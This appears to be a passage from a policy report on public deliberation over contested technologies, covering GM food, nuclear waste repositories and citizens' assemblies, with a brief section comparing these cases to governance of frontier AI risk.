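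In the debate's closed groups, two weeks of learning and discussion, much more than a leaflet offers, did not reliably make people favour the technology. The evidence is too thin to support the Times Higher Education headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*, which suggests the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. The groups had only 77 people, they chose some of their own reading, and nobody tracked a similar set of people who had not taken part.

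The evaluators also commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to match the British population. It began the day after the debate ended. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. More than half said they had mixed feelings. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the survey with the forms and concluded that the forms did not fully represent public opinion, which included a good deal of ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

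However, the forms reflected people's worries more accurately than their overall opinion of GM food. On the forms, 93 per cent said that not enough was known about it, and in the survey 85 per cent said the same about its long-term effects on health. Of those surveyed, 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to help regulate GM food, and only 19 per cent were confident that the government regulated it adequately. Yet most people saw possible benefits for developing countries. A minister could fairly have dismissed the claim that nearly everyone opposed GM food, but not the demand for better evidence and independent regulation.

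### What the government did with the debate

The evaluators found that people had enjoyed the workshops and national meetings and generally thought them fair. But the organisers had been slow to decide what the debate was for, had too little time, and had mostly reached people who were already interested. In another report by the evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues call the debate innovative but say it had several important flaws. The steering board had to fight even for the budget and time it got. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the funding was "cheese-paring" because the government did not really want many people to join in. His account may not be neutral, since he had left office by then.

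On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision in Parliament. Based on field trials that had compared the effects of GM and conventional crops on wildlife, she opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape under the conditions tested, but approved GM maize in principle, subject to further conditions. Hansard (2004) shows how differently the two main parties understood the public debate. John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, said it had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial growing, and asked what the point had been if the government ignored them. He treated the people who had filled in forms as if they were the whole country. Beckett replied that the debate had been meant only to explore people's concerns and questions, and never as a referendum.

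Beckett was right about the debate's official purpose, and said that the new rules on monitoring and labelling met the public's wish for caution. But the evaluators found no clear influence of the debate on the policy. Many participants had expected this. The government had consulted people without sharing the decision with them. It had promised to listen, but had not explained how the debate might affect its decision.

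In the end nobody grew the maize. Three weeks after Beckett's statement, Bayer, the only company with permission to grow it, dropped its plans. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's explanation that government restrictions had made the crop "economically non viable".

This experience does not seem to have put the public off such debates. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that 77 per cent of survey respondents thought debates like GM Nation? would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies. Most of them had not taken part, though, so they were judging the idea of such debates more than GM Nation? itself.

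### Where attitudes improved

Some later studies, mostly American, give the deficit model more support. In a survey designed to represent the US population, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the strongest opponents of GM food knew the least about science but thought they knew a lot. *Researchers find extremists who know the least drive public opinion on GMOs* (Food Safety News, 2019) suggests in its title that these people shape everyone else's views, but the survey could not show that. It also could not show that ignorance had caused their opposition, since the opposition may have come first. The finding also fits poorly with the British research mentioned earlier, in which well-informed people were often strongly for or strongly against agricultural biotechnology. But it points to a practical problem, since people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to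 read a leaflet about it.

*Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres et al., 2019) provides better evidence about cause. It reports that people who learned the basic science behind GM technology became more favourable to GM food. McPhetres and colleagues concluded that this gave "some support" to the deficit model and recommended teaching the science. Their participants were students who learned it over five weeks, so the result does not show what a company could achieve with an advertisement.

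The source of the information may matter as well as the amount. In May 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of GM crops. *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine report on genetically engineered crops* found that comments on Twitter became less negative after the review came out, and that people's views of the risks and benefits became more mixed, like the review's conclusions. This change was most likely among people with the least trust in scientific studies or university scientists. Other news could have contributed, but the result suggests that distrustful people can respond to a source that sets out both sides.

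Labelling is a different approach because it is not meant to persuade anyone. Food companies had long feared that labels would look like warnings. In 2016 Vermont became the first US state to require them on GM food, and Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared opinion there with opinion in the rest of the country, before and after labels appeared. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by about 19 per cent relative to elsewhere. Because the study covers only one state with mandatory labels, something else that happened there may explain part of the fall.

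These results conflict less with the European ones than they seem to. The beer and yoghurt experiment does not contradict the Vermont study, because every group, including the control group, chose from labelled products. The experiment tested the effect of adding a message to a label, not the effect of the label itself. The messages were also brief and mostly promotional, whereas McPhetres and colleagues spent several weeks teaching people how gene modification works. Such lessons may well ease some fears about eating GM food, but they do not cover who profits or who will pay for the damage if something goes wrong.

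Labels at least answer one complaint from the PABE groups, that people had no real choice about buying GM food. Participants wanted labels partly so that they could boycott it, and partly so that someone could trace any harm and take the food off the market. They also thought labels would show that the companies had "nothing to hide". Unlike advertising alone, labels make it easier for customers to refuse the food.

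## Why did communities refuse nuclear waste, and what changed where they agreed?

Shoppers who distrust GM food can avoid it if it is labeled, but people who live near a proposed nuclear waste site must either accept the site or fight it.

The most dangerous waste is spent fuel, the uranium that comes out of a reactor, which has to stay isolated for around 100,000 years. Most countries that have it plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock. Finland licensed the first one in October 2026. The United States started looking for a site years before Finland but still hasn't settled on one. It now has about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

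### Yucca Mountain

In 1982, after a plan to use a salt mine in Kansas had failed, Congress promised a fair search and passed a law telling the Department of Energy to compare several sites for a repository. The department was also to look for a second site later, so that one region would not have to take everything. By 1986 it had three candidates, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and had suspended the search for a second site in the east. In December 1987 Congress ended the comparison and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevadans called this the "Screw Nevada bill". Their state had no nuclear power plants, but the government had tested nuclear weapons there above ground in the 1950s, while assuring people downwind that they were safe. Nevada could object to the repository, but Congress could override the objection by a simple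 majority, and did so in 2002.

Slovic, Layman and Flynn report in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* that many officials and nuclear experts blamed opposition to nuclear waste on ignorance and irrationality. In June 1989 Nevada's legislature made it illegal to store high-level waste in the state.

The nuclear industry tried to change Nevadans' minds about the repository with advertising. SourceWatch's *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* says that an industry group, the American Nuclear Energy Council, began funding the campaign in January 1991, when surveys showed that Nevadans opposed the repository by four to one. A key adviser to the state's governor helped design it. The campaign plan used military jargon, calling television advertisements "air cover". The advertising tried to persuade people that the risks were small and that studies of the site should go ahead.

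Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada Initiative*, call the nuclear industry's advertising campaign in Nevada a "risk communication fiasco". They blame its managers for misunderstanding the controversy and for secretly trying to manipulate public opinion, but they think the main problem was that Nevadans did not trust the people behind the campaign. The advertisements addressed geology, while many Nevadans were angry about how Congress had picked their state and doubted that the Department of Energy would run the site safely. When the plan to manipulate opinion leaked, Nevadans had another reason to distrust the industry. Flynn and colleagues were not neutral, since the state of Nevada had paid for much of their research on the repository, but the industry did fail to win Nevadans over.

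Paying people did not look promising either. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports a survey in which 1,001 residents considered rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years. None of these significantly reduced opposition. Willingness to accept the repository depended more on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was, which depended partly on their trust in the department. The researchers suggested going back to a fair comparison of sites and giving local people some control over how the repository operated. The federal government did neither, and the Obama administration stopped the project in 2010 and 2011. Congress has not revived it.

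### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argues that conflicts like this come from a loss of trust that is very hard to reverse, not from public ignorance. In a test of whether bad news affects trust more than good news, 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community. They said whether each one would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the size of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful).

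Bad news had much more effect than good news. When the item was that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, 50 per cent of students rated its impact at 6 or 7, compared with only 18.3 per cent when the item was that they were healthier than average. This is known as the trust asymmetry, in which events that damage trust have more effect than events that build it.

The most effective piece of good news described an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant if they thought it unsafe. 38.4 per cent of students rated its effect 6 or 7. Careful staff training and a year without reported safety problems had much less effect. Even the board would have ranked only about average among the pieces of bad news.

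The asymmetry can be rational. An accident-free year is weak evidence that an operator is careful, because careless operators have such years too. Suppose a careful operator has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year without an accident, and a careless one has a 95 per cent chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability that the operator is careful from 50 to only about 51 per cent after an accident-free year, but lower it to about 2 per cent after an accident.

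The experiment was limited because students were guessing how they would react to imaginary events at an imaginary plant. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later found, in work on GM food, that the effect of good and bad news depends partly on what people already think of the technology. The asymmetry still suggests that Nevada's advertisers had a very poor chance of getting people to forget a bad history with a few reassuring messages, though it does not mean that trust can never recover.

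### Paying the neighbours

Economists' standard answer to local opposition was compensation. If a repository benefits a whole country but burdens one village, the country can pay the village enough to make it better off too. In spring 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a candidate site for a repository for the less radioactive kinds of waste. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) describes the results.

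When the researchers first asked residents whether they would permit a repository in their community, without mentioning money, 50.8 per cent said yes, 44.9 per cent said no and the rest did not mind. They then told the same people that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year, and support fell to 24.6 per cent. The sums were substantial, since the typical household in the survey had an income of 5,250 francs a month, but offering more made no significant difference. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) recounts that support also fell in a second survey of 206 people, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

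Frey and Jegen attribute this to "motivation crowding". A payment normally makes people more willing to do something, but if they were already willing out of civic duty, it can also weaken that motive by making them feel controlled or distrusted. In the Swiss survey, the loss of civic motivation outweighed the attraction of the money. Motivation crowding could also explain why payments did less damage in Nevada. Congress had forced the repository on the state, so few people there would have seen it as a civic duty, and payments had little of that motivation to weaken.

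Another possible explanation is that a large payment suggests the site is more dangerous than people had thought. In Simora's (2017) experiment on new power lines in Germany, with about 10,000 observations, payments to households reduced acceptance and payments to the community had no effect. The experiment could not show whether the household payments had crowded out people's sense of duty or suggested that the lines would harm them. The Swiss survey also asked everyone about the repository first without money and then with it, so some people may have changed their answer because being asked again made them suspicious. Crowding-out theory predicts that once payment has destroyed people's civic motivation, bigger payments should win some of them back. Bigger payments did not do so in the Swiss survey, though with only 86 to 117 people offered each sum, it could have missed a modest effect.

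Wolfenschiessen later supported the project when compensation was on offer. The village, the canton of Nidwalden and the national waste body signed an agreement in principle that included compensation, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. The decisive opposition came from the rest of the canton. In June 1995 the canton's voters rejected the repository by 52 to 48 per cent, according to Migenda and Nold's *The Swiss Concept*. In 2002 they rejected even a test tunnel, by 57.5 per cent. Nuclear Engineering International notes that voters in Wolfenschiessen, which would have gained financially, were in favour.

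A survey answer about an unexpected payment is a poor guide to how a village will vote on a package it has negotiated. In a later Swiss poll, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 per cent of respondents agreed with rewarding the host region as long as the reward was not excessive. Payments seem to cause the most trouble when they look like a way to buy people's agreement, and less when people have already had a say.

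### Finland, Sweden and Canada

From the 1980s, Finland's nuclear industry searched for suitable rock for a repository rather than asking for volunteers, and narrowed the choice to four municipalities. But a 1987 law gave the host municipality a veto that neither government nor parliament could override. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had the Olkiluoto nuclear plant, voted 20 to 7 in favour. Parliament approved the project almost unanimously the following year.

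The state then took almost five years to license the repository. Posiva, the company responsible for the waste, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The ministry wanted the safety regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline several times, and the regulator published its assessment only in August 2026. The government granted the licence on 22 October. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator must still inspect the site before disposal can begin, and that Posiva has given no start date. The company plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, finishing in the 2120s.

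Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, met angry protests when it started test drilling in the 1980s. By the end of the decade it knew that suitable rock was common in Sweden but, as it later told a visiting British committee, "you can't just turn up with a digger". In 1992 it invited every municipality in the country to take part in the search for a repository site, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NWS employees visit nuclear waste facilities in Sweden during international learning trip*. It asked only whether they would like to find out how a repository could affect them. Eight expressed interest, and SKB studied the rock in each, as well as the local economy and society to see what residents might gain, according to the committee's account in nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026).

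A municipality could also drop out. The northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. This delayed the company by years, but it showed other municipalities that asking questions did not commit them to anything. Swedish law also gave the host municipality a veto, though the government could have overridden it in narrow circumstances. Municipalities could hire their own experts with money from a national fund that the nuclear industry pays into, and environmental groups later used the same fund to check SKB's work.

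By the end, two municipalities with nuclear plants were competing for the repository. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. Both municipalities were to share in an investment programme worth up to 2 billion kronor, but three-quarters would go to the loser, so the money could not easily look like a bribe for accepting the repository.

Local consent did not settle the scientific questions. In 2018 an environmental court told the government that doubts remained about whether the copper canisters would corrode. The government approved the project in January 2022, and the court issued a permit in October 2024. SKB began work above ground in January 2025, but cannot start work underground until the radiation safety authority approves a new safety report. Swahn (2025) thought approval could take another two or three years, and that the first canister could go underground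 in the second half of the 2030s if all goes well.

Canada's first plan for burying nuclear waste failed before anyone had chosen a site. In the 1980s and 1990s, a state-owned company developed a design for burying the waste in the granite of northern Canada. A federal panel chaired by Blair Seaborn, a retired diplomat, held public hearings on the design and reported in 1998. The panel thought that, on balance, the company had shown the design to be technically safe enough for that early stage, but had not shown it to be safe from a social point of view. It also found no broad public support for the plan, and recommended that a new agency consult the public about a range of options.

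In 2002 Parliament told the nuclear utilities to set up such an agency, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). It spent three years consulting people about what to do with the waste, and some 18,000 Canadians contributed. The consultation included day-long dialogues in which 462 citizens learned about the choices and discussed them. The NWMO again recommended a deep repository, but this time after asking the public what a good plan would need to include. The waste would be buried in stages, and later generations could revisit the decisions and retrieve the waste.

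The search for a host began in 2010. Twenty-two communities came forward, and each could withdraw at any time before signing a final agreement. The NWMO paid for them to take part and hire independent advisers. In July 2024 the council of Ignace, a small town in north-western Ontario, agreed to be a host after 77 per cent of participants in a local vote were in favour. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community near the site, agreed in November to let the project proceed to detailed study, but said this was not final approval. The NWMO selected the site that month.

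The repository does not yet have a licence. NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026) reports that the federal review was still under way in November 2026. Law's *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (2026) reports that in September the federal government gave notice that it might declare the $26-billion repository a project of national interest, which could streamline federal approvals. The council of Dryden, a city near the site, voted to oppose such a declaration, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026).

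Dryden's objection shows that local consent requires someone to decide who counts as local. Ignace agreed to host the waste, but other towns are also near the site, and trucks or trains will carry the waste through many more. Wolfenschiessen had the same disagreement with the rest of its canton, Nidwalden, which vetoed the project. Swiss lawmakers later abolished that veto, and in 2022 the national waste agency chose a new site near the German border. Its spokesperson explained the earlier defeat by saying, "We did not communicate enough before", according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland as it is in Sweden?* That may be true, but two referendums had given Nidwalden's voters two chances to hear the arguments.

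### Was it the process, or the jobs and the trust?

The successes may have had causes other than the veto, since nobody has assigned vetoes to towns at random. The most obvious is that the Finnish and Swedish hosts already had nuclear plants. Their residents knew people who worked in the industry, depended on its wages and already lived beside spent fuel in temporary storage. *Forsmark vaults make advances*, in Nuclear Engineering International, notes that Oskarshamn, the Swedish runner-up, stored the whole country's spent fuel. Storuman and Malå, which voted no, had no reactors.

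Local nuclear jobs clearly matter, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for a community to agree. Ignace agreed although it has no reactor. In England, the area around Sellafield depends heavily on the nuclear industry, and in 2013 two district councils there voted to continue looking for a repository site. Cumbria County Council, which also had to agree, voted no, and the search in the area stopped. Ignace also suggests that a town with few employers may accept risks that a richer one would refuse. The World Nuclear News report *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026) describes a C$50 million centre planned for the town. A right to withdraw protects a town less when it badly needs the money.

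Trust in the state could also explain why some communities agreed. Finns and Swedes trust their public institutions more than most people do, and Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named a stable society among the prerequisites for the licence. But the Swiss also trust their institutions, and Nidwalden refused twice. Sweden was also a high-trust country in the 1980s, when people protested against the drilling. Comparing the same country at different times removes some of the differences between nations. In both Sweden and Canada, the industry made progress after it gave communities more control, but twenty or thirty years passed in between, so other things changed too. Most plausibly, trust and nuclear jobs made agreement easier, and the right to refuse made it safer for a community to start talking.

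SKB, Posiva and the NWMO all acknowledged the risks and published a great deal of technical material. Residents could also question that material with help from people the developer did not employ, or from a regulator that could stop the project, and they could still say no after hearing the answers.

### The jury that said no

In 2016 a royal commission in South Australia recommended a much larger commercial project, in which the state would store and bury other countries' spent fuel. The commission thought this could earn more than A$100 billion. The state government then set up a citizens' jury, a form of citizens' assembly, to consider it. About 350 jurors were chosen by lottery from people who had responded to random invitations. Over six days they read the evidence and questioned witnesses they had chosen themselves.

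In November 2016 about two-thirds of a citizens' jury in South Australia said that the state should not store other countries' nuclear waste under any circumstances. The jurors doubted the economic forecasts, which relied heavily on one consultancy's work, and did not trust the government to deliver the project. Many also gave weight to the opposition of Aboriginal communities, who remembered the British nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s and whose land the state might have used. The premier, Jay Weatherill, suggested a referendum, but the opposition party came out against the project, and by mid-2017 the government had dropped it.

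Most jurors still said no after learning far more than they could have from a leaflet. The invitations may have attracted people with strong views, so we cannot infer from the jury exactly how the whole state would have decided after the same six days. But a government that convenes a jury to obtain consent misunderstands its purpose. Deliberation can also favour a technology, as it did a year later when a deliberative poll in South Korea backed finishing two reactors. Organisers who would accept only one of these results are trying to persuade people.

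### AI has no host community

Some of this experience applies to catastrophic AI risk. An AI company that hides a safety problem will probably lose more trust than it can earn through years of good conduct, and people may want advice from experts the company does not pay. But the repositories that went ahead depended on local communities having a veto, and it is hard to see who would have one over AI.

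People living near the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository can refuse it, but a frontier AI model (one of the most capable) isn't tied to a site in this way. Voters can turn away a data centre, as many US towns did in November 2026, but the company can build it elsewhere and the finished model will still affect them. If the model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could live in a country that had no say in the model's development. A national government could forbid the training or release of a model within its borders, but could not on its own protect its citizens from one built abroad.

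Nuclear waste and AI also differ in the alternatives available. Spent fuel already exists, so if a town refuses a repository, the fuel stays in temporary storage somewhere else. With a future AI model, one option is not to build it. Participants in Canada's dialogue could discuss how to deal with an existing danger, but people discussing AI would also have to consider whether to create the danger at all.

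Communities also had more time to consider nuclear waste than the public has to consider a new AI model. Eurajoki's council voted on the repository more than 26 years before Finland granted the operating licence, and Swedish municipalities could spend years studying a proposal because disposal wasn't urgent. AI companies release new models every few months. A town with doubts about a repository can ask for another study before anyone buries a canister, but by the time a citizens' jury finishes assessing an AI model, millions of people may already be using its successor.

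## What has deliberative engagement achieved, and where has it failed?

A citizens' jury is slow partly because its organisers must find people who resemble the population, teach them a subject that most of them know little about, and give them time to argue. Governments have still used such groups often. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* reports 733 deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023, based on OECD data. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, and its advice describes good practice, which real assemblies do not always follow.

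### From the lottery to the official reply

Organisers usually hold two lotteries. In the first, they invite between 2,000 and 30,000 people at random, any of whom can volunteer. In the second, they draw members from the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, place of residence and something like education or type of job. This matching is called stratification. If a quarter of adults have no diploma, about a quarter of the members should have none either, even if graduates volunteer far more often. Some organisers also match people's opinions on the issue, so that sceptics get their share of seats. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends paying members and covering childcare, so that people who could not otherwise take part can do so.

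The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, was meant to have 150 members. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers generated 300,000 random telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and chose 190 of those who were willing to take part. In the end, 159 people counted as members, and 104 people attended every session.

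Before the members meet, specialists with differing views prepare an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of speakers. Members question these speakers and can ask for others. They also talk in small groups, where a facilitator tries to give everyone a turn. The groups bring their ideas to the full assembly, which discusses them and votes on a set of recommendations. DemocracyNext advises at least four full days for this, and many national assemblies have taken 15 to 25.

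An organisation independent of the government should run the process. The government helps set the question at the start. At the end, it should respond publicly to the recommendations and report on how it is carrying out the ones it accepts.

### How a deliberative poll differs

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to estimate what a population would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing papers. Participants then talk in small groups and question experts, as in an assembly, before answering the same survey questions again. They answer individually and don't write a joint report, so nobody has to agree with the group.

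Researchers running a deliberative poll can give the same questionnaire to a control group that does not deliberate. If opinion changes only among the participants, events in the news are unlikely to be the reason. Assemblies rarely allow such a clean comparison, but their members can propose their own options, whereas poll participants can only rate options that someone else wrote.

### What participants learn

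*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) describes an online deliberative poll on climate and energy, held in the United States in September 2021 with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Participants met by video in 104 small groups. Software ran the discussions, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting people who had not spoken.

On average, participants answered 62 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly beforehand and 78 per cent afterwards, according to *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?*, a Persuasion article by Fishkin and Larry Diamond, who also worked on the project. A gain of 16 points is respectable for busy adults, but it doesn't measure how much they remembered a year later.

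In France the evidence is weaker, because nobody published a test of what members knew before and after. Many members said publicly that a talk by the climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte had radically changed their attitude to climate change. Of the 65 members who answered a survey in the final session, 92 per cent named outside experts among their most important sources. But Giraudet and colleagues, who watched the proceedings, noted that speakers took turns and could not challenge each other's evidence, and that organisers did not always distinguish academics from campaigners. Members therefore had little help in working out who was right when experts disagreed.

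### Whether their views change, and for how long

In Kahan's survey, described earlier, Americans with the most scientific knowledge were furthest apart on climate change, but participants in the US poll gained knowledge and ended up closer together. Before deliberating, 35 per cent of Republicans and 92 per cent of Democrats agreed that human emissions were causing rising temperatures. Afterwards, 54 per cent of Republicans did. Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Answers to 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties changed significantly compared with the control group.

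Democrats' views shifted too, becoming more favourable to new nuclear plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how fast to act.

Fishkin and colleagues explain the narrowing with the psychologist Ziva Kunda's idea that people try to reach the right answer, rather than the one their side prefers, when they think their views will matter and when they have to give reasons for them. Someone who reads a leaflet at home meets neither condition. This would help explain why a deliberative poll moved Republicans by 19 points while a sentence about scientific agreement hardly moves anyone. But all the participants read the briefing papers, heard from the experts and took part in the discussion, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changed their minds. A critic could also suspect that the briefing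 papers were biased, because nearly all the changes went in one direction. The papers set out arguments for and against each proposal, though, and balanced papers can still move people one way if the evidence is stronger on that side.

The changes in opinion may fade. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that most participants in a similar US event, held in person over three days in 2019, eventually returned to their earlier policy views, though they stayed more interested in politics. When asked whether people go back to their old opinions once they are home, the organisers of the climate poll said that they do "to some degree", according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*.

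Fishkin and colleagues questioned the participants and the control group again before the 2022 congressional elections. Participants who considered climate their most important voting issue were about 10 per cent more likely to want a Democratic Congress than their counterparts in the control group, while those who considered it unimportant were 23 per cent less likely. The poll seems to have made people's votes depend more on their views about climate.

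Good arguments probably explain some of the change in opinion after deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that this change is associated with people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, but the finding is a correlation and depends on how the researchers define a good argument. The paper also suggests that the usual measures of polarisation can miss shifts in how opinions are arranged.

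An outburst by a few members can also sway the rest. At the start of the French Convention, 72 of 136 members surveyed supported a higher carbon tax. The subject was delicate because a planned increase had set off the Yellow Vest protests, which led President Emmanuel Macron to call the Convention. During the second session, a few members angrily interrupted economists who were explaining the arguments for and against the tax, and said they were not there to make up for the government's failings. The Convention never returned to the subject. At the end, 57 per cent of those who voted favoured waiting five years before discussing an increase. The two questions differed, and people had respectable reasons to oppose the tax, but most members never heard the economists' full arguments.

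### What governments did with the results

Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, found that researchers judge deliberation's influence on policy by checking whether decisions match the recommendations, whether policymakers took the recommendations into account, or whether the process changed how the political system works. The first check is the easiest to do and the easiest to misread, since a government may adopt a recommendation it had already planned to carry out.

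South Korea is the clearest case of influence, because the citizens decided the opposite of what the president had promised. Moon Jae-in had pledged to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and work stopped in July 2017 while a state commission organised a deliberative poll. According to Participedia, a website that documents public participation, 478 of the 500 people invited came to the first meeting in September. The commission sent them a 70-page sourcebook. It wrote the chapters on procedure and science, and had the main supporters and opponents write one each. After a final three-day meeting in October, 471 people voted.

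In the poll, 59.5 per cent favoured resuming construction and 40.5 per cent opposed it (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Moon accepted the result and asked people who had supported the pledge to do the same (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*). The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the poll for allowing too little time and giving too little weight to people who lived near the plant. These residents, whose worries had grown after an earthquake less than 50 kilometres away, had no veto, unlike the town council of Eurajoki in Finland.

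Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge in 2016. The assembly, best known for its recommendations on abortion, spent two weekends in 2017 on climate change. At least 80 per cent of the members who voted backed each of its 13 climate recommendations, which included higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities and a tax on farm emissions. A special parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendations, and the government drew on the committee's report for its 2019 climate plan. The government later wrote a rising carbon tax into law but did not introduce the tax on farm emissions, the recommendation that farmers would have fought hardest. The assembly therefore influenced policy largely through elected politicians.

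A later Irish assembly, on biodiversity loss, followed a similar process. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) recounts that a cross-party committee supported all its recommendations and that the government supported all but ten in its official 2024 response. Supporting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, so this response is an early result at best.

Climate Assembly UK had a weaker position from the start, because six House of Commons committees had commissioned it, not the government. Its 108 members met over six weekends in early 2020, the last three online, to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Four-fifths of them supported flight taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. The government of the time had never promised to follow the assembly's recommendations, and it did not introduce a frequent-flyer tax.

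Macron had promised that the French Convention's measures would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The members had to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". In June 2020 they submitted 149 proposals, from compulsory home renovation to a crime of ecocide. A week later Macron accepted 146 and rejected a 4 per cent tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

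Counts differ on how many of the 149 recommendations France then adopted. In *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, the campaign network Réseau Action Climat listed 12 measures that the government described as partly or fully done but that the network said were missing from the 2021 budget bill. An independent count in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations, and another 51 per cent in modified form. The total is therefore 20 or 71 per cent, depending on whether modified measures are included. A simple count also gives a ban on an advertisement the same weight as the renovation of millions of homes. In its early 2021 assessment of its climate bill, the government estimated that the measures would deliver between half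 and two-thirds of the emissions target.

In February 2021, members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10, and 2.5 for how far it would achieve the target fairly. Some were evidently voting in protest, since about 20 of the 96 ballots on the first question were zeros, and a similar number of members gave zeros to many individual measures regardless of what the government had done about them. Members still gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6 for their potential to improve democracy. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, treats the case as a warning to states not to make promises they cannot keep.

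Averchenkova and colleagues think the Convention had more influence than people generally assume, because some of its recommendations were new to the political debate. By contrast, Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025) reports on a study which found that 57 citizens' councils in Germany had only a marginal direct effect on laws and decisions. The study was commissioned by New Generation, a climate movement that runs its own citizens' council.

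### Whether the wider public trusts the result

Surveys differ on how many people in France had heard of the Convention. One found that two-thirds had by June 2020, when the Convention finished its work. In the survey by Giraudet and colleagues, only 22 per cent knew about it that spring, and 42 per cent did in the autumn. Of those who knew about it in the autumn, 74 per cent doubted that its members were representative. Respondents also suspected, reasonably, that the government would take only the measures it liked. Yet when the surveyors described the measures proposed for a referendum, more than 65 per cent supported each one.

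Its views on assemblies in general were just as mixed. Only 28 per cent of respondents in the autumn survey were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, but 63 per cent wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws. Perhaps some trusted parliament even less. DemocracyNext cites a 2020 survey in which an average of 77 per cent of people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States thought it important for governments to create citizens' assemblies. Such answers show that people like the idea, but a government needs them to accept a particular verdict, even if they dislike it.

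In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of deliberation's long-term effects on participants and its effects on everyone else. They judged that the evidence for most of these effects was still tentative. Giraudet and colleagues are more hopeful and point to growing evidence from the United States, Canada and Ireland that assemblies can win support among the wider public. Some studies in this field are survey experiments in which researchers tell people about an assembly's results and measure their reaction. Such experiments cannot show how many people would hear about the results outside the study.

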